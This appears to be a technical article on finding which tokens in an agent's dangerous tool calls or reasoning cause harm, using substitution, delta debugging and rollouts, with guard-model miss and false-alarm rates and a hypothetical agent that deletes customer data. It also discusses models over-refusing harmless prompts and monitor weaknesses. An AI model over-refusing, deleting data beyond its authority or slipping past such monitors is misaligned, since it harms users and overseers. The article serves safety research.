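$$E_t = D(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D(x_{t\leftarrow r_k})$$

where $r_1$ to $r_K$ are plausible replacements. If the effect is close to $D(x)$, the danger nearly always disappears when the token changes. If it is close to zero, the token makes no difference.

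### What to put in the token's place

The answer depends heavily on the replacements. In the earlier example, `rm -rf /srv/app/data`, suppose the judge gives 0.9 to deleting `data` or `uploads`, 0 to deleting `cache` or the empty directory `tmp`, and 1 to deleting all of `/srv/app`.

| Replacement for `data` | Mean danger score after the edit | Effect of `data` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (deletion) | 1.0 | −0.1 |
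| A neutral filler, `xxxx` | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy's other choices (`uploads` 60%, `cache` 40%) | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Other real directories (`uploads`, `cache`, `tmp`) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Deleting `data` produces a more dangerous command, so the token appears to make the call slightly safer. Replacing `data` with the filler `xxxx` gives it a sensible effect of 0.9, but nearly every other token gets the same effect because the replacement mostly measures whether the command still works. For example, `app` and `rm` also get 0.9, since `/srv/xxxx/data` doesn't exist and neither does a program called `xxxx`.

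Sampling replacements from the policy gives a low effect, 0.36, because the agent's most likely alternative is just as destructive. This makes it a poor way to find the tokens that determine harm, but it is useful for predicting the effect of training. If a penalty removed `data` and its probability went to the other directories in proportion to their existing probabilities, the danger would fall by roughly 0.36.

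Real alternatives are the best replacements for finding harm-determining tokens. A tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments, helps to generate them but isn't enough, because it may only require a path to be a string, and `xxxx` is a string. International bank account numbers contain check digits, so changing one digit usually makes the number invalid. The bank then rejects the transfer, and every digit seems to determine the harm. Developers should replace the whole account number with another real one, then put the mask's weight on the first token that differs.

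One could also use the lowest score instead of the mean, since a token is harm-determining if even one replacement makes the call safe. But a single wrong verdict could then mark a harmless token as harm-determining. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of dangerous edits at random, the chance of at least one such error in ten replacements is about 40%.

The software must also be able to parse the edited call, because a monitor and a sandbox can treat broken calls in opposite ways. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a language model that checks calls before they run and blocks a call if the check fails or times out. If removing a bracket causes such a failure, the edited call still counts as dangerous, so the bracket seems harmless. In a sandbox, the same broken call does nothing, so the bracket seems to be what made the original dangerous. Neither result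 shows whether the bracket contributed to the danger, so developers should record a third verdict, "unresolved".

### Delta debugging

Trying ten replacements for each of 40 tokens takes 400 verdicts for a single call. Programmers use delta debugging to cut an input that crashes a program down to the part responsible. It changes many parts of the input at once, so it needs far fewer verdicts when the danger is in one place. Its main algorithm, ddmin, comes from Zeller and Hildebrandt. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes it in terms of differences between a run that works and a run that fails.

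For tool calls, the working run is the benign variant and the failing run is the agent's call. Each difference is an argument whose value is not the same in both calls. A test takes some arguments from the agent's call and the rest from the benign variant, so every test is a complete call.

1. Split the differences into two groups and test each group on its own. If one is dangerous, discard the rest and start again with that group.
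2. Otherwise, leave out one group at a time and test what remains. If that is still dangerous, drop the group for good and continue with the others.
3. If neither works, double the number of groups and repeat.
4. Stop when each group holds a single difference and none can be left out.

Suppose the agent's email differs from the safe one in all five arguments. The payroll file must not leave the company, but sending an agenda to the client's general inbox is harmless.

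| Test | Arguments from the agent's call | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `to`, `cc` | safe |
| 2 | `subject`, `body`, `attachment` | dangerous |
| 3 | `subject` | safe |
| 4 | `body`, `attachment` | dangerous |
| 5 | `body` | safe |
| 6 | `attachment` | dangerous |

The search ends with `attachment`, so the wrong address was harmless. It took six verdicts, while testing the arguments one at a time would have taken only five. Halving saves tests when there are more units. When one difference causes the failure by itself, ddmin needs at most about $2\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ differences, which is about 11 for 40 tokens. (The formula gives 4.6 for five arguments, but this run took more because five doesn't split evenly.) The worst case is $n^2+3n$ tests, or 40 for five arguments and 1,720 for 40 tokens.

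Unresolved tests are usually the reason a search needs so many tests. Zeller used ddmin on a 755-character C program that crashed a compiler. Two tests cut it to 188 characters, but reaching the final 77 characters took another 731 tests because most of the later deletions produced invalid C. This is a good reason to work with whole arguments for as long as possible.

The result of ddmin is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single remaining difference makes the failure disappear. Removing two at once might still leave a smaller failing input. Ruling out every smaller failing input requires testing nearly every subset, and 40 tokens have about a trillion subsets. The result also may not be the only cause. In 57 tests, ddmin reduced an 896-line web page that crashed a browser to one selection menu, but the page contained several menus, and others could also have caused the crash.

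For a token mask, this means every argument ddmin returns is harm-determining in the *reduced* call. In the agent's original call, another argument may cause the same harm by itself, so correcting the attachment might not be enough. Scoring the original call with only the attachment corrected shows whether it is.

Another version shrinks the failing input while adding to the working one until they differ as little as possible. In one example, it found the decisive character of a web page in seven tests. Applied to tool calls, it would end with a safe call and a dangerous one that differ in a single argument, the kind of pair SafeCoder's loss requires.

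The choice of units also affects how many tests are needed. *WDD* (2024) splits the input into groups of similar length in tokens, instead of groups with the same number of units, and needed 23% fewer tests in a simulation with 5,000 random lists. The simulation was based on the assumption that long units are more likely to matter. In an email, the body is the long unit, but an address of a few tokens can alone make sending it dangerous, so the reduction may not carry over.

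### From crashes to refusals

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to language models that refuse harmless requests. A model asked how to kill a Python process, for example, may refuse because of the word "kill". The method removes parts of the prompt, sends the rest to the model and checks whether it still refuses. It removes whole sentences first, and moves on to words only when one sentence is left. Another model then rewrites the remaining fragment, for example by changing "kill" to "terminate".

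The ddmin search took few model calls, an average of 14.11 per prompt across six models and two collections of prompts, but the prompts were short. It averaged 10.57 calls for prompts averaging 8.45 words and 17.66 calls for prompts averaging 18.43 words, or roughly one call per word.

Rewriting only the fragment ended 86% of the refusals on one collection, XSTest, but only 52% on the other, OR-Bench. Rewriting the entire prompt ended about 64% on OR-Bench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to other triggers that the search had left in the prompt. Some rewrites may also have failed because they had to preserve the prompt's meaning, and with it whatever caused the refusal. In either case, knowing that a fragment is enough to cause a refusal is often not enough to work out which change would prevent it.

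Delta debugging also assumes that the reduced input fails for the same reason as the original, an assumption that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for refusals. Zeller ran into this problem with random input that crashed a text formatter. When any crash counted as a failure, ddmin cut 1,000 characters to two or three, but when the program had to crash at the same place as before, more than 50 remained. A reduced tool call can likewise be dangerous in a new way, for instance because the agent's recipient list doesn't suit the benign variant's attachment. A danger score alone can't distinguish the new danger from the original one, but a sandbox test can check whether the same records left the company.

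The judge in DDOR was Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small model that classifies text for safety. It only had to recognise refusals, and it disagreed with three experts on just six of the 400 answers they labelled. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on a harder task, deciding whether 300 prompts were themselves harmful, and it flagged 75% of the safe ones. Scoring a tool call is much more like the second task than the first, so the judge's accuracy on refusals is no guide to what an agent developer can expect.

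### How good the judges are

Rules are the most predictable way to judge a call. A parser reads the arguments and compares them with a list, such as directories that must never be deleted. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of attacks on tool-using agents, compared rules with language models that check each call against a written policy. The rules wrongly blocked none of the benign calls, while two versions of the model-based check blocked 4.3% and 8.2%. The rules needed no model calls, but someone had to derive them from the policy by hand. They blocked only three of 232 calls, so the comparison is little evidence of how many dangerous calls they would catch. Rules can also raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that flagged 29.3% of benign runs.

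Guard models are language models trained to recognise unsafe behaviour. Older ones moderate text, so they are little use when the harm lies in a tool call's arguments. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a transfer to an outdated account number, which no filter on the agent's language can intercept. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, a benchmark for single tool calls, and TS-Guard, a guard model trained to check them. TS-Bench has 7,188 labelled test calls, including some in which the tool is harmless but its arguments are not. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call, writes a short analysis and rates the call safe, controversial or unsafe. Its accuracy was between 85% and 95% on the three parts of the benchmark. The 95% came from a dataset that had also supplied some of its training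 examples, although from other domains.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a guard that must stop actions the user didn't authorise. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick filter flags suspicious calls, and a slower check with written reasoning decides whether to allow them. The table shows how often this system and three others are wrong. The first three rows follow from the accuracy and recall Mou and colleagues published for AgentDojo, the part of TS-Bench that tests attempts to hijack the agent through outside text.

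| Judge | Dangerous calls missed, % | Safe calls flagged, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TS-Guard | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 | 0 | 62.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, a text moderator | 78.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Code's guard, on real calls | 17 | 0.4 |

The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the guard missed 5.7%. The guard has probably improved since then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that hardening cut the guard's misses on another set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

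GPT-4o's row shows a problem that is worse for substitution than for ordinary monitoring. Mou and colleagues found that an attack anywhere in the history was often enough for models to flag a harmless call. About a quarter of the false alarms from *StepGuard* (2026), another guard for single calls, were cases where the context was suspicious but the agent had handled it safely. Because substitution leaves the history unchanged, a judge that reacts mainly to the history gives every edit the same high score, and no token appears to have any effect. A better test of a judge for this purpose is whether it can tell the safe member of a near-identical pair from the dangerous one.

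The judge also needs the relevant facts. Anthropic's guard originally received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, partly to keep hostile text in tool results away from it. Without the directory listing that shows customer records in `data`, it would have had to guess the contents from the name. Anthropic later added some information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command would discard.

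ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), an early simulator, uses a language model to imitate tools and write the results they might return, so developers can test a risky call without building the tool. However, the simulated server may not behave like the real one. Running the edited call on a copy of the server avoids this problem and is the most reliable way to judge a deletion. For an email, this can show what left the company and where it went, but developers still need rules or a model to judge whether the recipient was allowed to have it.

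Sandboxes are slow, so it makes sense to search with a fast judge and confirm the result in a realistic environment. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the short descriptions a coding agent uses to choose among instruction files. It runs ddmin on clauses, because single words rarely carry enough meaning alone, and tests each candidate with a simulated choice that takes about two seconds. The simulation can wrongly indicate that a clause is safe to remove, so *SkillReducer* then tests the shortened text in the real agent and restores clauses if the test fails.

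Asking people to score the edits can be unreliable. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve commands in a coding session and included one that was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, while the automatic guard stopped 89%. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts, about 5% stopped it. The testers didn't know this was the point of the study, so people explicitly looking for danger should do better, but they are still likely to stop reading when given 40 versions of the same command.

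### How judge errors become mask errors

Suppose a dangerous call has 40 tokens, one of which is harm-determining. The developers make one substitution per token, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, independently for each edit. On average, two of the 40 verdicts are wrong, and nearly all of the errors fall on the 39 harmless tokens. The mask therefore contains about two false marks along with the correct one, so only about a third of the penalised tokens are harm-determining. The chance that all 40 verdicts are right is 13%.

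False marks occur when the judge misses a danger. Replacing a harmless token leaves the call dangerous, and if the judge passes the new call, the token looks decisive. The 17% miss rate of Claude Code's guard would therefore produce between six and seven false marks, while its 0.4% false-alarm rate hardly matters here. For TS-Guard, the figure would be about four. These are probably overestimates, because a judge that flags the original call as dangerous is likely to flag most near-copies too.

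Repeating each query helps when the errors are random. A majority vote over three independent queries per edit lowers the error rate from 5% to 0.7%, and the expected number of wrong verdicts from 2 to 0.3. This takes 120 queries instead of 40.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, repeat queries more selectively. They use ddmin to shorten the examples in a prompt while keeping the model's answer the same. Whenever a shorter prompt seems to work, they run it again and treat it as unresolved if the second answer differs. The second run catches the more damaging kind of mistake, in which a judge labels a harmless half dangerous and ddmin permanently discards the half that contains the real cause. If the judge instead labels the dangerous half safe, ddmin can usually recover by trying smaller groups.

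Repeating a query doesn't correct errors that the judge makes every time. If four of the five percentage points of error are consistent, three queries per edit still leave 1.6 wrong verdicts. Real judges make such errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard recognised the dangerous action but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Attempts to fix this by changing the guard's instructions did more harm than good.

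Consistent errors can also put the whole mask on the wrong tokens. If a judge rates every `rm -rf` as equally dangerous, replacing `data` with `cache` in the path doesn't change the score. The score drops only when `rm` is replaced, so the penalty would fall on `rm` and teach the agent not to clean up disks at all.

A second judge with different weaknesses can help. When Zhou and colleagues screened prompts for harm with two models, the models missed 9.1% and 2.5% of the harmful ones separately but only 0.5% together. Together they also raised a few more false alarms than the better model alone (5.9% against 3.9%).

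Asking about five arguments instead of 40 tokens also reduces errors. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time then averages one error in every four calls. Once the developers know which argument matters, they can find the first differing token without a judge by comparing the argument's value with the safe one. They can then check that one substitution in a sandbox.

Nobody appears to have used this procedure to place a training penalty on an agent's tool call. DDOR changes prompts without training a model. TS-Guard and Claude Code's guard block calls or send feedback to the agent. Mou and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the guard rather than the agent, and they spread the reward evenly over all the tokens the guard writes. The individual steps all exist, but they still need to be combined and tested to see whether the agent becomes safer without losing the ability to do the task.

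Even with a perfect judge, substitution would miss a pivotal token such as "biggest" in the agent's plan, because editing the plan doesn't change the command until the agent continues from the edited plan and writes a new command.

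## Re-running a model from each token of a failed answer

To test whether "biggest" is pivotal, the developers have the disk-cleaning agent continue many times from just before the word and many times from just after it. They then compare how often it deletes the customer records in each case. Researchers call each continuation a rollout.

Most research on this method uses math problems, where a program can check the final answer. These studies measure the chance of success and look for tokens where it drops. For an agent, success means finishing without the harmful outcome, so a drop in the chance of success is a rise in the danger $V_t$.

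### Pivotal token search

Running rollouts from every token is expensive. Microsoft reduced the cost when it trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, call their procedure pivotal token search:

1. Estimate the chance of success before the first token of an answer and after the last one. If the two differ by less than a threshold, stop.
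2. Otherwise, cut the text in two, estimate the chance of success at the cut, and apply the same test to each part.
3. Repeat until the change across a part is below the threshold or the part is a single token. A single token with a large change is pivotal.

If a 512-token answer contains one pivotal token and is otherwise steady, the search needs estimates at only 11 positions.

Abdin and colleagues illustrate pivotal tokens with GPT-4o's answer to a math problem that it solves 31% of the time. They ran 529 rollouts from each token and marked the tokens that changed the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. Writing "negative" at one point made success likely, and writing "(a" later made failure a risk again. The model had given "(a" a probability of only 0.12, so if the whole answer were used as the preferred example in DPO, training would strongly raise that probability, even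 though the token nearly ruined the solution.

To avoid this, each of their training pairs consists of two single tokens, a preferred one that raises the chance of success and a rejected one that lowers it. Both come from rollouts the search has already sampled. The prompt is the question plus everything before the pivotal token. The loss applies only to these two tokens, so the pair needs no separate mask.

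Training on about 250,000 examples raised Phi-4's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 77.1% to 80.5%, and on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 47.3% to 53.6%. A round of DPO on whole answers, by itself, reached 77.6% on MATH and 52.4% on GPQA. The two rounds used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of single-token pairs.

Many of the pivotal tokens were not mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could multiply both sides by each denominator in turn or cross-multiply. Both methods are valid, but Phi-4 was more likely to reach the right answer when it cross-multiplied. An agent might similarly do better with a dedicated cleanup tool than with shell commands. Penalizing the agent for choosing shell commands would make accidents rarer, but it wouldn't teach the agent which directories to keep.

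The search can also miss pivotal tokens because it compares the chance of success only at the ends of each part. If the chance falls and then recovers within a part, it is similar at both ends, so the search stops dividing that part. Abdin and colleagues' guarantee that the search finds every pivotal token holds only if the chance moves nearly in one direction throughout. Agents that check their own work often break this condition.

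### Critical tokens and the mistakes people mark

In the same year, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, ran 64 rollouts from every token of wrong answers by Llama-3-8B. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% at every later position. They found a critical token in all 100 answers they took from the MATH training set, and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

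They also compared each critical token with the token that human annotators had marked as the error.

| Position of the critical token | GSM8K, % of answers | MATH, % of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| Before it | 33 | 56 |
| After it | 32 | 31 |

An earlier phrase can make the error almost inevitable, as "biggest" did in the agent's plan, so the critical token can come before the error. It can also come after the error, because the model still has some chance of correcting it.

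Most critical tokens were not the marked error, but they still affected whether the model reached the right answer. When Lin and colleagues made the model write any other token at the position of a critical token, about 30% of continuations reached the right answer. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved over 90% of the problems at least once.

For the disk-cleaning agent, an annotator would mark `data` in the command. If agents behaved like Llama-3-8B on these problems, a penalty placed by this method would miss the marked token in 65% to 87% of cases. Developers who want to penalise the harmful argument itself should therefore compare the call with a benign variant or replace the argument, and use rollouts to find out what led the agent to that argument.

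The figures won't apply exactly to agents, because an agent can't restore records after `rm` has deleted them the way a model can correct a wrong sum three lines later. The point of no return therefore comes no later than the end of the call, and most of the mismatch for agents should be tokens in the plan.

Those tokens may also be awkward to penalise. Of the 100 critical tokens in GSM8K, 15 were punctuation marks and 18 were function words. A comma may well be where one agent's run went wrong, but penalising it is useful only if the model learns to link the penalty to that context. Single-token pairs help because they also raise the probability of a specific alternative at the same position.

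Lin and colleagues used rollouts only for this analysis. To choose tokens for training, they compared the probabilities from two models. On GSM8K, this comparison took as little as 0.002% of the compute that rollouts would need.

### Telling a drop from noise

Most of the drop in the chance of success may come before the point where no rollout succeeds. A token that cuts the chance from 60% to 5% isn't critical by Lin and colleagues' definition, but a later one that cuts it from 5% to zero may be. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for the large drop instead.

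The difficulty is that estimates from 64 rollouts fluctuate. If the true chance of success is 50% before and after a token, the two estimates will typically differ by several points, and sometimes by more than ten. Ko and colleagues therefore use a threshold that adapts to the expected noise. If $\hat{s}_t$ is the share of $N$ rollouts that succeed after token $t$, the token is a cliff when

$$\hat{s}_{t-1}-\hat{s}_t > \tau + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{s}_{t-1}(1-\hat{s}_{t-1})}{N}+\frac{\hat{s}_t(1-\hat{s}_t)}{N}}$$

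The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $N = 64$, a drop has to exceed 18 to 24 points, depending on the two rates. A fall from 19% to zero counts, but the larger fall from 60% to 40% doesn't, because estimates near 50% are the noisiest.

Ko and colleagues tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on 230 problems each. In one answer, Llama-3.1-8B factorised 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, writing 7 instead of 3. The chance of success collapsed at that 7, so in this case the cliff was the mistaken token itself.

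The 1,610 answers took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per answer. The computation grows with the square of an answer's length, because a longer answer has more starting points and its rollouts are longer on average. With $N$ rollouts from each token, an answer of $T$ tokens requires generating about $NT^2/2$ new tokens, or 32 million when $N = 64$ and $T = 1{,}000$. Answers to grade-school problems took about 34 minutes of processor time each, while answers to problems from AIME, a hard math competition, took seven and a half hours each. An agent's rollouts may also have to run tools, each time on a fresh copy of the server.

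Checking only every few tokens takes less compute but misses most cliffs. Comparing the ends of four-token chunks found 41% of them, and comparing the ends of 32-token chunks found 35%. Pivotal token search also compares the ends of segments, so it is likely to miss many cliffs.

To test whether cliffs matter, Ko and colleagues re-ran models from just before and just after the first cliff in wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, another set of grade-school problems, 60% of attempts from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. Restarting before the first cliff also worked better than restarting before the critical token in 18 of 19 combinations of model and benchmark.

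An answer can still end correctly after a cliff, as 32.4% of the 358 answers with at least one cliff did. In an AIME answer by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. It recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. Neither cliff was the arithmetic error itself. An agent might likewise plan to delete `data` but decide against it after listing the contents. Developers who collect cliffs from such runs should make sure they penalise the risky plan and not the check that follows it.

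### Tokens the model is almost certain to write

A token that the model was going to write anyway can't change the outcome much. The danger before a token is an average over all the tokens that could come next, so if the model writes a given token with probability $p$,

$$V_t - V_{t-1} = (1-p)(V_t - V_{\text{alt}})$$

where $V_{\text{alt}}$ is the average danger after the alternatives. The change can never exceed $1-p$, which is one percentage point for the `data` that the agent's plan had made 99% likely. No number of rollouts will reveal a cliff there.

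Ko and colleagues nevertheless report many such cliffs, which they sort into three types. In deterministic cliffs, the model gave the token a probability above 99%. In uncertain cliffs, the token was the most likely choice but had a lower probability. In sampled-off cliffs, the model happened to sample a less likely token. Deterministic cliffs make up 48% of the cliffs for Qwen3-8B, 22% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9% for Llama-3.2-1B.

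These are almost certainly false alarms. The study's sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, so a token with a probability above 99% is the only one left. Every rollout started just before that token begins with it and then follows the same distribution as rollouts started just after it, so the true drop is zero.

Noise can produce this many false alarms. If the true chance of success stays at 50% throughout a 300-token answer, the adaptive threshold will flag about one token by accident, because it tests each token separately. The fresh rollouts also suggest that noise is the cause. Detection required a drop of at least 18 points, but on wrong answers by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the average gap in fresh rollouts was only 2 to 15 points, depending on the benchmark. For the Llama models, which have few deterministic cliffs, it was 20 to 37 points on the two easier benchmarks. Some of these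 averages cover only three or four answers. Noise may also explain some of the cliffs that chunks missed, since a single estimate that is too low by chance creates a drop and a recovery within two tokens.

Fixing this takes little compute. Developers can discard any candidate token whose probability was above about 80%, since it can't have caused a drop of more than 20 points, and then confirm the rest with new rollouts.

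Ko and colleagues also trained models on the three types separately. Their method, Cliff-DPO, uses single-token pairs, like Phi-4's. The rejected token is the cliff, and the preferred tokens come from the ten most likely alternatives, each tested with 64 rollouts. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, % | Llama-3.2-1B, % | Qwen3-0.6B, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.2 | 39.3 | 61.5 |
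| DPO on whole answers | 83.2 | 40.8 | 63.0 |
| Cliff-DPO, deterministic | 82.1 | 41.5 | 63.7 |
| Cliff-DPO, uncertain | 84.6 | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Cliff-DPO, sampled-off | 83.1 | 45.6 | 66.8 |

Training on uncertain cliffs beat ordinary DPO on all three models while applying a loss to 15,000 to 21,000 tokens instead of 2 to 3 million. Deterministic cliffs helped least. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong preference for these tokens, which training lowered by at most 0.06 percentage points. That preference does make training harder, but if the deterministic cliffs are false alarms, training on them would also have taught the model nothing useful.

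The deterministic sets were smaller, too. When Ko and colleagues cut the other sets to the same size, the uncertain and sampled-off cliffs kept a small lead on two models, but on Llama-3.2-1B the deterministic cliffs did best on two of three benchmarks. If the positions of the deterministic cliffs are mostly noise, some of the benefit of Cliff-DPO has little to do with finding the right token. Training on pairs at randomly chosen positions would measure how much, and would be a useful control for anyone who trains an agent this way.

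### When the same rollouts give different results

To start a rollout in the middle of an answer, researchers usually send the text up to that point to the model as a new prompt. They assume this returns the model to the state it was in when it wrote the next token. Matteson tested this assumption in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) and found that it holds only approximately.

The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. On a graphics processor, the order depends on which other requests the processor is handling and on whether the model reads a text all at once or writes it token by token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a slight difference can change which one the software picks, and that changes the rest of the rollout.

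Matteson studied positions where the most likely token was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. From each position, the model attempted the problem usually four times with the token it had originally written, and the same number of times with the best alternative. The difference between the two success rates is the token's estimated effect. Matteson computed this estimate in three passes with identical random seeds. The first pass continued from the stored state of the original run, the second repeated the first exactly, and the third fed the text back in as a new prompt.

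Even the two identical passes disagreed on whether the effect was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of cases, excluding positions where every pass gave zero. Re-feeding raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of the changes were between zero and a small effect, and the effect reversed sign in at most 6.2% of cases. The errors showed no clear bias, so averages over many tokens are fairly reliable.

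Selecting individual tokens is much less reliable. Matteson picked every token with an estimated effect of at least 50 points, as a developer might when building a mask. Of the tokens selected in either the first pass or the re-fed pass, 34% to 90% were selected in both, depending on the model and settings. For the two identical passes, the overlap was 63% to 96%. Agreement was highest with 16 rollouts per option.

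Batch-invariant kernels remove the problem because they add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the other requests. With these kernels, all three passes gave identical results at all 395 positions tested. They are the better choice where available. Where they aren't, Matteson recommends continuing from the stored state. Matteson also recommends repeating the measurement once in every case to see how much it changes.

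Identical results can still be inaccurate. All three passes used the same seeds, so the kernels removed the rounding differences but not the sampling error. With four rollouts per option, the standard error of an effect can be as large as 35 points, so a developer could get the same wrong mask every time.

### Forcing an alternative and masking a sentence

The developers can easily remove the factor $1-p$, which hides near-certain tokens, by forbidding the original token in the second set of rollouts. The difference is then $V_t - V_{\text{alt}}$. If the agent writes `cache` when it can't write `data`, and then finishes safely, the difference is 100 points instead of at most one.

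*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) applies this idea to whole actions of software agents. The method restores the sandbox to its state before an action, makes the agent take a different one, and compares the results. For a long run, the developers could first use this method to find the decisive call, then examine its tokens.

Forced rollouts give more information than replacing the argument and asking a judge, because the agent keeps acting after the edit. If it deletes `cache`, finds that the disk is still nearly full and then deletes `data`, the replacement only postponed the harm.

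*TACO* (2026) uses much less compute to evaluate calls to tools that help a model answer questions about images. It makes the model answer once just before a tool call and once after it, and scores both answers. The difference shows whether the call and the reasoning that followed helped, but not which of their tokens mattered. The method also requires the model to be able to answer early, and an agent halfway through a disk cleanup has no early answer to score.

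Another option is to skip the rollouts and mask parts of the reasoning. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace a sentence or calculation $s$ with filler tokens and measure how the probability of the final answer $a$ changes:

$$D(s) = \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s}) - \log P(a \mid x, r)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the reasoning and $r_{-s}$ is the reasoning with $s$ masked. A strongly negative value means the model relied on the masked part. Each version needs only one pass through the model, so 5 to 10 passes are enough for a typical answer. Khandoga and colleagues used the scores to give important parts more weight in reinforcement learning. This made training 32% to 74% slower and raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points for three models, though only one of the three final differences was statistically significant. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy.

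The method gave no improvement on coding problems. Khandoga and colleagues suggest this is because a program is correct only if many parts are right at once, so no single part has a large effect. Their software also looked for arithmetic and sentences rather than loops and function calls.

A tool call is written like code, but here it works more like a final answer, because the developers can treat the dangerous call as $a$ and mask one sentence of the plan at a time. Masking "I will clear the biggest directory, which is data" should make `rm -rf /srv/app/data` much less likely. The method doesn't require a correct answer, and it found parts of about equal importance in correct and incorrect solutions. Its main weakness is that models rarely see a row of padding tokens in the middle of a text, so some of the change in the call's probability may just be a reaction to strange input.

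### Catastrophes that never appear in the rollouts

Phi-4's developers used only questions that the model solved 20% to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in easier or harder ones. A deployed agent should fail far less often than the model did on those questions. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent causes a destructive deletion in one of every 10,000 runs. The chance that 64 rollouts contain no such deletion is $0.9999^{64}$, or 99.4%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 30,000 rollouts from a single position in the text.

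The judge's false alarms add to the problem. Claude Code's guard flags 0.4% of safe calls. If a judge with the same false-alarm rate checked one call per rollout, 10,000 rollouts would produce about 40 false alarms and one real deletion.

Reinforcement learning on whole runs doesn't avoid this. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that such training can separate good tokens from bad ones without explicit search, because the updates to tokens shared by good and bad answers largely cancel out. In their experiments, the tokens that training made more likely had better rollout results than those it made less likely, even within failed answers. But the effect shrank or reversed when nearly all the answers in a group had the same reward, and if only one run in 10,000 ends in disaster, nearly every group contains only safe runs.

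The developers can do much better if they already have one example of the dangerous behaviour. It may come from a logged accident or another model, or a person may have written it. They feed the text to the model one token at a time and start rollouts after each token, so the model doesn't have to reach those positions by chance.

Suppose that in the recorded run the agent writes "I will clear the biggest directory" and then runs `rm -rf /srv/app/data`. At three positions in this text, the model could plausibly have sampled a different token. It assigned a probability close to 1 to each of the other tokens.

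- "biggest" has a probability of 0.0005. The agent normally names the cache here.
- `rm` has a probability of 0.2. Otherwise the agent lists the directories first, sees the customer records and leaves them alone.
- `data` has a probability of 0.5. The alternatives are `uploads` at 0.3, which is just as destructive, and `cache` at 0.2.

After `rm`, the danger is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and after "biggest" it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The route through "biggest" therefore adds 0.0005 × 0.16 = 0.00008 to the total danger. Other plans add 0.00002, bringing the total to 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

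| Text fed in | True danger | Dangerous rollouts expected out of 64 | Probability of the recorded ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to "the" | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.00005 |
| Up to "biggest" | 0.16 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Up to `rm` | 0.8 | 51 | 0.5 |
| Up to `data` | 1 | 64 | 1 |

None of the rollouts started before "biggest" end in a deletion, but about ten of those started after it do. The developers have found a pivotal token, although the policy almost never writes it.

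However, the dangers should be compared as ratios. By Ko and colleagues' rule, the rise at "biggest" from nearly zero to 16 points falls just short of the threshold, and the largest jump is at `rm`. But "biggest" multiplies the danger by 1,600, while `rm` multiplies it by only 5. If training made the agent name the cache here instead of writing "biggest", 80% of the total danger would disappear.

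Calculating a ratio requires an estimate of the danger before "biggest", but 64 rollouts from there will almost always give zero. The last column of the table instead gives the probability of the recorded ending, which can be calculated without rollouts. One pass of the model over the recorded text gives the probability of every token, and multiplying these from a given point onwards gives the probability of the ending from that point.

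This is only a lower bound on the danger, so a low value doesn't show that the agent is safe. The agent can cause the same harm in other ways, such as deleting `uploads`, writing the command differently or running a script. In the table, the bound is half the true danger at the start, and in practice it will usually be a much smaller fraction. If the same deletion has 20 equally likely wordings, each has only a twentieth of the deletion's total probability.

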